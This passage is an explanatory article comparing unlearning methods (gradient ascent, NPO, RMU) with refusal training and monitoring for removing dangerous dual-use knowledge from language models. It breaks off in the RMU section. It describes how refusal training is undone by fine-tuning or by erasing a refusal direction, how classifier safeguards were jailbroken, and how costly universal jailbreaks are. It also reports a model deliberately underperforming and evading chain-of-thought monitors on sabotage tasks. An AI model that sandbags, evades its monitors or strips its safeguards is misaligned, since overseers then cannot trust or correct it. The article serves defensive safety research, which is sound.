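# Removing Harmful Knowledge from Language Models: Robust Unlearning and Gradient Routing Compared with Refusal Training and Monitoring

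## What a language model knows, and who might misuse it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. Its developer trains it on web pages, books, code and scientific papers, and a model that predicts this text well learns much of what it contains. Most of this knowledge is harmless, but a small part could help someone do serious damage. Developers usually leave that part in the model and restrict access to it, by training the model to decline certain requests (refusal training) and by checking its inputs and outputs (monitoring). They can instead try to ensure that the model does not hold the knowledge at all, by leaving documents that contain it out of the training data, confining what the model learns from such documents to parts of the network that they can later delete, or erasing the knowledge after training (unlearning). Interest in removal comes from the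 worry that safeguards can fail while the model still has the knowledge.

The knowledge that people might misuse is nearly always *dual-use*, meaning that it also has good uses. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives virology and cybersecurity as examples. Virology helps researchers make vaccines but could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and knowledge of software flaws can be used to patch a system or break into it. The harmful parts of such subjects are hard to isolate. A model may combine pieces of information that look harmless individually, as *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out, so a developer who erases enough to prevent the harm may also erase much of the benefit. Anthropic acknowledges that general knowledge and some dangerous abilities may be too entangled for any method to separate.

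### Learning by prediction

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training. The developer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model in stretches. For each stretch, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. For example, *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) uses the test prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of". Suppose the model gives "Italy" a probability of 0.02 early in training. The *loss* on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. If the model later gives "Italy" a probability of 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.22. At a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

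A model's average loss over many tokens measures how badly it predicts a body of text, so it is a rough gauge of what the model knows. A model with low loss on virology papers it has never seen has learned some virology. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) use this measure throughout *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's post, but acknowledge that it may not fully capture what a model can do.

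What the model predicts depends on its *parameters*, or weights: the numbers inside the network, roughly eight billion of them in a fairly small model such as LLaMA 3.1 8B. After each batch of text the training program computes the *gradient*, a list that gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone grew a little. The program then moves every parameter a small step the other way. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, the update is

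θ ← θ − η∇L

and training repeats it over billions of tokens or more. No step in this procedure files a fact under a heading. A sentence about a virus and a sentence about a football club both nudge more or less the whole network, a tiny amount at a time.

*Fine-tuning* is the same procedure, restarted from a finished model on a smaller and more selective set of text, and it takes far less computation. Roland and colleagues pretrained one model on about 16 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on about half a million, or one token for every 32,000, to test how easily a missing subject would come back. *Post-training* is the developer's own round of fine-tuning and related methods, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. Anyone else who obtains the parameters can also fine-tune the model, for whatever purpose they choose.

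### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks (32 of them in LLaMA 3.1 8B). Researchers call the running vector at each position the *residual stream*. Every block reads from it and adds its result.

Each block has two working parts. *Attention heads* move information between positions. At the last word of the Colosseum prompt, for example, a head can fetch what earlier blocks have gathered at the word "Colosseum". The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and adds associated knowledge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a strong "cat" signal in the stream, which leads an MLP layer to add "mammal" and "furriness". MLP layers hold more than two thirds of a model's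 parameters and consist of *neurons*. A neuron here is a pair of vectors, following the definition in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026). One vector detects a pattern in the stream, and the other writes something back when the pattern is there.

The numbers these parts compute between prompt and answer are called *hidden activations*. Unlike the parameters, which stay fixed, activations are computed anew for each prompt. A developer can therefore disrupt the activations that a dangerous question produces while changing few of the parameters, and several unlearning methods do roughly that.

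### Why a fact has no single address

Language models mostly spread each fact across many components, which makes it harder to remove. When Chughtai and colleagues traced how a 2.8-billion-parameter model completes prompts like the one about the Colosseum, they found four kinds of component, each contributing to the answer independently. Some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the probability of things associated with it, including both Rome and Italy. Others attend only to the words "country of" and raise the probability of many countries. A third group of heads does some of both, and the MLPs also raise the probability of many countries. Most of these components cannot give the right answer alone, but their combined contributions are largest for "Italy".

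In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that a model needs to recall one fact. They ran a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and, in some layers, swapped in the activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it could recall the fact without those layers. They did this for 2,000 facts in each of two models. The average fact needed about six layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B and about eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the input layer, and the layers were often not neighbours. For 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen, they also found a different set of layers that could do the same job.

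Hochman and colleagues did not search exhaustively, so the true redundancy is probably higher. They also could not tell whether a model uses the backup route in normal operation or whether the route is left over from training. Even if the route is normally unused, an attacker might still be able to use it to recover a fact that someone has tried to delete, although they did not test this.

Knowing where a model seems to store a fact may not help in changing it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that the model GPT-J could recall. They located each fact by causal tracing. This involved adding random noise to the subject of the prompt, then restoring the original activations a few layers at a time to see which restoration brought the answer back. They then tried to overwrite the facts at different layers. The choice of layer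 explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result for the individual fact raised that figure by 0.1 percentage points.

Neurons also serve several functions, so one neuron may respond to city names, date formats and programming tokens, depending on context. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains this by *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, with some interference. Rare features are likely candidates for this overlap. If this explanation is right, specialist knowledge of dangerous subjects is a likely candidate too, because it is rare in ordinary text, and deleting the neurons that carry it would damage whatever else they carry.

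Yona and colleagues have the best evidence that some knowledge can be reached through a single neuron. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, they searched for neurons that fire consistently for one well-known person or place, then reversed the sign of each neuron's activation. Doing this to the "Obama" neuron cut a normalised score for recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 and barely changed recall about Trump. They found a similarly selective effect for 131 of 200 entities. But the causal evidence was weaker in the other six models, and the entities were all famous. Yona and colleagues also describe the neurons as access points, and blocking access to facts does not show that the model has lost them.

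### Refusing, suppressing and removing

A language model that gives no useful answer to a specialist question in virology may be able to answer but decline because post-training taught it to refuse. It may also hold the answer in its parameters while ordinary prompts no longer bring it out, which is *suppression*. Or the answer may not be in its parameters at all, which is *removal*. These cases can look identical to the user. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) examines whether unlearning achieves removal, which is the main point of dispute about unlearning.

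Removal has a strict definition for the case in which the developer can list the offending documents. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, set it out as follows. Let D be all the training data, F the *forget set*, whose influence the developer wants to eliminate, and R the *retain set*, which is everything else in D. The yardstick is the model that would have come out of training on R alone. Training involves chance, so the comparison is between distributions of models: unlearning succeeds approximately if

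Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

where Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R the model retrained without F, 𝓛 the distribution of each, Dist a chosen measure of distance and τ the tolerance. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be the same.

A model that fits this definition may still answer some questions about the forget set correctly. Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, leaving out certain topics. On stories about one missing topic, it still predicted text as well as a model trained on the full data did about 65% of the way through training, because predicting a story mostly requires knowing ordinary English. Yoon and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks that reward low scores, noting that a model that refuses everything scores perfectly but behaves nothing like the retrained model.

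Dangerous knowledge fits the strict definition poorly because nobody gives the developer a list of documents to remove. The target is a policy, and the developer has to decide, for instance, whether a ban on weapons advice also covers the general chemistry around it. Yoon and colleagues would therefore reserve the word "unlearning" for the strict case. Most researchers use it more loosely, for any change to a trained model that is meant to remove chosen knowledge. In this looser sense, the forget set is a sample of text that represents the unwanted subject, and the retain set is text on which the model should still perform well. Roland and colleagues, for example, want high loss on the forget set and low loss on the retain set.

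Researchers also disagree on where suppression ends and erasure begins. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can recover it without further training. Some unlearning methods pass this test even though light fine-tuning can bring part of the knowledge back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reserves "true forgetting" for a model equivalent to one that never saw the forget set, and places most gradient-based methods at the bottom of its scale. A theoretical argument in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) supports the stricter view. The last part of a network, which turns hidden activations into words, can become insensitive to a subject while earlier layers still encode it, so a model that outputs nothing about the subject may still contain any amount of knowledge about it.

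The looser test is reasonable if attackers can only type prompts, but poor if they can fine-tune the model.

### Three adversaries

The *prompt-only user* reaches the model through a chat window or programming interface, sees only its output and cannot change its parameters. This person can rephrase a request, lie about their purpose, split a question into parts and try again later, but refusals and monitoring both make misuse harder.

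The *weight holder* has a copy of the model's parameters. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, and a few people could get those of a closed model by theft. A weight holder can read the hidden activations, fine-tune the model on any data they choose, and run it on their own machines, outside the developer's monitoring. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which gives those customers some of the same abilities without giving them the weights.

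The *misaligned model* differs from the other cases because the adversary is the system itself. A model is misaligned if training has left it with aims that its developers did not intend. Refusal training offers little against such a model, because a model with bad aims may stop refusing. Lacking the knowledge would hamper it whatever its aims. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) argues on these grounds that removal could make a takeover attempt by an AI system harder. Roger expects the benefit to disappear with radically superintelligent systems, and he thinks that a model could rederive some kinds of information, given enough time to reason.

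### Where a developer can step in

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) sorts the available controls by whether they act on the data, the learning process, or the system around the finished model. The five controls relevant here can be sorted the same way.

| When | What the developer does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Data filtering | Which documents the model learns from |
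| During pretraining | Gradient routing | Which parameters learn from which documents |
| After pretraining | Unlearning | Parameters that already hold the knowledge |
| In post-training | Refusal training | How the model responds to certain requests |
| In use | Monitoring | Nothing in the model; it blocks or flags traffic |

The boundaries are blurry because some work called unlearning does not aim to remove knowledge. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between methods that try to remove knowledge and methods that only try to keep it out of the output. The second kind can act on the prompt, the hidden activations or the final probabilities without changing the stored knowledge.

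If a developer learns that a subject is dangerous only after pretraining, filtering the training data or using gradient routing would mean training the model again, which is very expensive for a large model. The remaining options are unlearning, refusal training and monitoring.

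## Refusal training and monitoring: how they work and where they fail

Refusal training changes the model's parameters, so every copy starts out with it. Most monitoring runs beside the model on the developer's servers, so it protects only the copies the developer hosts.

### How a model learns to refuse

A model that has only been pretrained rarely refuses harmful requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to the pretrained version of Llama-2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta. GPT-4 rated 68.6% of the answers harmful. The chat version, which Meta had trained to refuse, gave almost no harmful answers.

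Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the replies in example conversations, using the same gradient updates as in pretraining. Some of these conversations pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. Preference training follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, a second model trained on human judgements scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a scoring model. When the request is harmful, the preferred answer is the refusal. This training penalises only the harmful answer, so the model can still retain the knowledge needed to give it.

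Refusals tend to open with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues took pretrained models, which had no refusal training, started their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", and let them continue. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama-2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Google's Gemma 7B. Both models had learned from ordinary text that an apology is seldom followed by a set of instructions.

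A developer can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its opening words. To see whether training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their pretrained versions at each position in a harmful answer. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

D = Σ π_chat(y) ln [π_chat(y) / π_base(y)]

The sum runs over every possible next token y, and each probability π(y) is conditioned on the request and the harmful answer so far. D is zero where the two models assign the same probabilities. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so a few words into a harmful answer the chat model predicted the rest much as the pretrained model would. Accordingly, the chance that the chat models would produce a harmful answer rose from near zero to over 50% when the answer already had a harmful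 opening.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals do not write ones that begin by helping and then stop. In RLHF, the model soon starts nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, so training rarely penalizes the later part of a harmful answer.

Refusal also looks shallow from inside the network. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each they found one direction in the residual stream, a fixed pattern in the model's internal activations, that largely controlled whether the model refused. Erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions and barely affected their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, as when Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits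 of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". In a standard test of 159 harmful requests, Qwen models with the direction erased complied with about 80%, while Llama-2 models with it erased complied with 4% to 23% under default settings and over 60% under others.

Later work has complicated this picture. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals of unclear requests, and found a distinct direction for each. Erasing a direction left several other components of refusal in place. But steering a model along any of the directions led to a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so the kinds of refusal do seem to share a core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two further results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues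 found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated the direction for refusing from a direction that represents the request as harmful. An attack can therefore switch off a model's refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

That finding is useful to developers because they can read the signal even when the model does not act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the signal gets clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, as long as developers read it at the markers that open the assistant's turn and not at the words of the answer.

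Developers can also train refusal to extend past the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues trained a model on responses that start harmful and then turn into a refusal, which made it more robust to several kinds of attack. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training. The method's average suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer was 9.0, against 3.3 for standard DPO. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long sessions. "A few tokens deep" therefore describes the open models of 2024 better than the best hosted models now.

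### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

The next layer uses classifiers, which do not depend on the model's own behaviour. A classifier is a program, usually a smaller language model, that scores text as harmful or harmless. An input classifier scores the user's request and can block it before the model answers. An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it.

The best-documented system is Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of rules about what is allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what is not, such as helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The developers expand this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and adding known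 styles of jailbreak, and they fine-tune the classifiers on the result. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

Anthropic tested its classifier system with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts aimed at Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without classifiers, 86% of the prompts succeeded, so the model's own refusal training stopped only 14%. Anthropic reports that 4.4% succeeded with classifiers. The classifiers also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

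People had slightly more success against the classifiers than one might expect from the automated test. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 testers to attack an early version that refused many more harmless requests, and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal* jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a dangerous subject. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic later acknowledged that someone had found one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty on the first-generation system.

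Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their further testing showed that attackers could exploit the separation between the input and output classifiers, since an answer that looks innocent alone may be plainly harmful when read with the question. They replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. This was more robust but needed 50% more computation, so they put a detector that needs very little computation in front of it.

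That detector is a *linear probe*, which reads the guarded model's hidden activations. For each token it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the model's activations at that token, from all layers joined into one long vector, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has to compute h anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The scores are averaged over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm. When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the system calls in a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45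 on the classifier. The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack each version. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computation, relative to the older system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
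|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the firmest result. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computation, down from 23.7%. The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with the three to four expected at the older system's rate, but the difference could be due to chance. Anthropic also reports an 87% fall in refusals, which is measured from the original 0.38%, while the fall from the 0.073% in the table is about a third.

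No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using substantial effort and automated tools. Getting past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues warn that, given the gap between those two results, attackers can probably find methods that reduce performance less.

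### Watching accounts and reading reasoning

A classifier that judges one conversation at a time will miss a person who spreads a project over many innocent-looking ones, so developers also review accounts. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists detecting and banning malicious users among the common safeguards. Account review can also inform refusals. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A banned user can try again under a new name, so bans are only as effective as the developer's ability to connect the two accounts.

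Chain-of-thought monitoring is mainly a defence against the misaligned model. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A second model checks this text and the first model's actions for signs of deception, sabotage or rule-breaking. OpenAI monitors for misaligned behaviour in all outside use where Astra operates tools. Inside the company, it monitors full records, including chains of thought.

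Chain-of-thought monitoring only works if the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing. AISI calls the extent to which monitors can catch a system its *monitorability*. OpenAI's September 2026 overview says Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

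OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, that it saw no sign of messages concealed in innocent text, and that Astra is better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but to the extent that the flags depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, a drop in monitorability would also lower the count.

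Models may continue to become harder to monitor. Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same blocks repeatedly and so can do more of its work outside the written text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they mainly feared the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody can read a model's reasoning. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported, based on AISI's own pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

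### One set of weights, several levels of safeguard

Since classifiers and account rules are separate from the model's parameters, a developer can serve the same model to different customers with different restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has additional safeguards against certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and other dual-use fields. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and only certain US organisations can use it, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

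The arrangement began in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed certain requests about biology, chemistry or hacking to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 rather than simply refusing them. This lets users with legitimate questions still get an answer while giving less capable help to those with dangerous ones. The protection depends on the system recognising these requests, because unrecognised ones go to the stronger model.

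OpenAI faces the same problem with Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its safety framework. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra anyway, with stronger protections against harmful cyber use and the stricter treatment of flagged accounts.

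In an AISI test with these safeguards disabled, Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The simulation had no human defenders, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on a well-staffed company. Still, they show that the ability is fully present in a model whose public version is supposed to withhold it. Models with removable modules, discussed later, would vary the knowledge itself from one customer to another.

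### What outside testers have found

AISI's December 2025 report gives the broadest independent record of attacks on these safeguards. Its testers, posing as attackers, found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested, and the answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. But the safeguards were getting harder to break. For two leading models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to break the protections against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

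Protection also varied widely between systems and topics. Simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and a model that was well defended on biology was often much weaker on other topics. More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the models in a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concluded that robustness depended on how much effort the company had put into its defences.

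In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, ran several hundred thousand automated attack prompts against four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports an estimate of $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 across all subjects and $24 for cyber attacks alone. The estimate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

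This is consistent with AISI's finding that every system breaks, because AISI used skilled people who could invent new attacks, whereas FAR.AI's figures assume a low-effort attacker with an automated kit. FAR.AI warns that expertise multiplied the number of successful jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. A jailbreak cost above $14,000 is a real obstacle to a casual attacker, but that attacker can switch to the model that costs $58 to jailbreak.

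Independent checking has become harder for AISI since then. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 to test before release, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites reports that the White House asked both companies to hold back their September models until US authorities had tested them. AISI did test Astra, but where it has no access, the public evidence on new safeguards comes more from the companies that built them and the testers they choose to admit.

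### Copies that the developer does not run

Someone who has the model's weights can run it without most of these layers, because classifiers, account records and chain-of-thought monitors are separate from the model. Even a probe that reads the model's activations works only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it. The developer never sees the requests, so it has no account to ban, and it cannot patch a copy it does not control.

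Refusal training stays with a model when its weights are copied, but it is easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two update steps, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo refusal training because refusal depends mostly on the first few words of a response. A chat model gives a very low probability to a compliant opening, so the loss on those first tokens is high and their gradients are large. The model already predicts the rest of a harmful answer fairly well, so fine-tuning changes the opening first and most, and needs to add little new information. Earlier studies that Qi and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals too, so a customer may remove some of them unintentionally.

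Qi and colleagues reduced the damage with a modified training objective that discourages large changes to the first few tokens. A developer that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model could impose this objective, but someone with a private copy would have no reason to use it. AISI's findings on open-weight models are consistent with this. Its testers broke them about as quickly as the least defended closed systems, and it found only limited progress in protecting them, even in academic work.

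### What these layers do well

Keeping the monitor separate from the model is an advantage when the model stays on the developer's servers. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can rewrite the constitution, generate new examples and train a new classifier without changing the model. When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer can block it for every user at once. AISI lists such quick fixes among the reasons that safeguards have improved. OpenAI also tests new models against jailbreaks that worked on old ones.

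Monitoring also produces information about attackers. Each blocked attempt leaves a record tied to an account, which the developer can review, restrict or close. FAR.AI describes the attacker's search for a weak model as a race in which the attacker may alert security staff. When a model lacks the harmful knowledge, the developer learns of failed attempts to get it only if someone is also monitoring requests.

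Refusals and monitors can also address harms that depend little on rare knowledge. OpenAI's tests of Astra cover unauthorised transactions, data loss, help with fraud and behaviour towards users under 18. An assistant that empties the wrong account or deletes the wrong files is using ordinary skills, which a developer could not remove without ruining the product.

AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling, so someone will eventually have one without protections. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay cheap and widespread access to a dangerous ability and give defenders time to prepare, a period AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". The buffer may be short, since AISI estimated in the same report that the best open models lag the best closed ones by four to eight months.

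## Unlearning after training: how the methods work

Unlearning starts with a trained model, a forget set and a retain set. The developer then trains the model further to raise its loss on the forget set while keeping its loss on the retain set roughly unchanged. The methods differ mainly in how they raise the forget-set loss, and most of the difficulty is in doing so without also raising the retain-set loss.

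Much unlearning research began with personal and copyrighted data. When a privacy law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation obliges a company to delete someone's records, the company has a list of the documents to remove. A developer worried about weapons has no such list, so unlearning a dangerous subject has to extend to facts that the forget set leaves out. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* argues that suppression is enough for copyrighted text in ordinary conditions, because the harm comes from reproducing it, but that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting. None of the methods it reviews reliably achieves that.

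### Gradient ascent

The simplest method runs training in reverse on the forget set. Its objective is

L = −L_F + λ · L_R

where L_F is the average loss on the forget set, L_R the average loss on the retain set, and λ the weight that the developer gives to retention. Training still moves the parameters so as to lower L, and the minus sign means that this raises L_F. The hope is that climbing will undo what the model learned by descending on the same text.

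In practice, gradient ascent tends to wreck the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization* and trace it to the shape of the loss. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. It has no upper limit, rising from 3.9 at p = 0.02 to 9.2 at p = 0.0001 and 13.8 at p = 0.000001, so the objective rewards pushing p lower however little the model still knows.

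Gradient ascent also does not weaken as the model forgets. A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the gradient on its score has size 1 − p. In ordinary training, this shrinks towards zero as the model learns. In gradient ascent, it grows from 0.2 when p is 0.8 to 0.98 when p is 0.02, then stays close to 1. The method therefore pushes hardest on text the model can no longer predict, and because the same parameters serve many purposes, each push disturbs other abilities.

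Zhang and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictional authors. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on all of the biographies and then tried to make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors are fictional, they could also train a comparison model that had never seen the biographies to be unlearned. Under gradient ascent alone, the model's general ability quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. On the 1% task, forgetting peaked at the sixth update and then collapsed, even with a retain term. Stopping early could avoid this, but the right stopping point varied between tasks with no discernible pattern.

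The damage also doesn't show that the unlearning was thorough. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, gradient ascent takes the model along a new path instead of retracing the original training, and this path leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts direct preference optimisation, one of the methods for teaching refusals. It drops the preferred answer from each pair and keeps only the rejected one, which is the text to forget:

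L_NPO = (2/β) · average over the forget set of ln[1 + (p_θ / p_ref)^β]

Here p_θ is the probability the current model assigns to the forget text, p_ref is the probability the original model assigned to it, and β is a positive number the developer chooses. As p_θ approaches zero, the logarithm approaches ln 1 = 0, so the loss cannot fall below zero. The developer usually adds a retain term, as in gradient ascent.

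The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

W = 2p_θ^β / (p_θ^β + p_ref^β)

With β = 1, W starts at 1 because p_θ equals p_ref, so both methods take the same first step. Once the model gives a forget example a tenth of its original probability, W is about 0.18, and at a hundredth it is about 0.02. By then NPO has nearly stopped updating on that example, whereas gradient ascent would still apply the full gradient. If β is close to zero, W stays near 1 and NPO behaves almost like gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only to its logarithm under NPO.

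On TOFU, they used a statistical test to compare the unlearned model's outputs with those of the comparison model, and counted forgetting as meaningful if the p-value was above 0.05. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain term passed while preserving most of the model's general ability. With the retain term reweighted, it also passed at 50% and 90%. This standard is lenient, because failing to detect a difference between two models is weaker evidence than showing that they match. But the answers did look more like those of a model that had never read the biographies. They were fluent and followed the usual form, but had the wrong details.

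Raising the weight on the retain term from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general ability, but raising it further made forgetting worse again. The initial improvement surprised Zhang and colleagues, who suspect that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO changes the facts in it.

NPO has its own weakness, which *Simplicity Prevails* calls reference model bias. NPO measures progress relative to the model before unlearning, so W starts at 1 for every example, however well the model had memorized it. The smoothing therefore does little in the early steps, and NPO distributes unlearning poorly between easy and difficult examples. *Simplicity Prevails* proposes a simpler version, SimNPO, to correct this.

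### Representation misdirection

Gradient ascent and NPO act on the probabilities that come out of the model. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced, acts on the hidden activations partway through. Before training begins, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, picks a layer, and draws a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed. The objective is

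L = average over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · average over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − h_frozen(t)‖²

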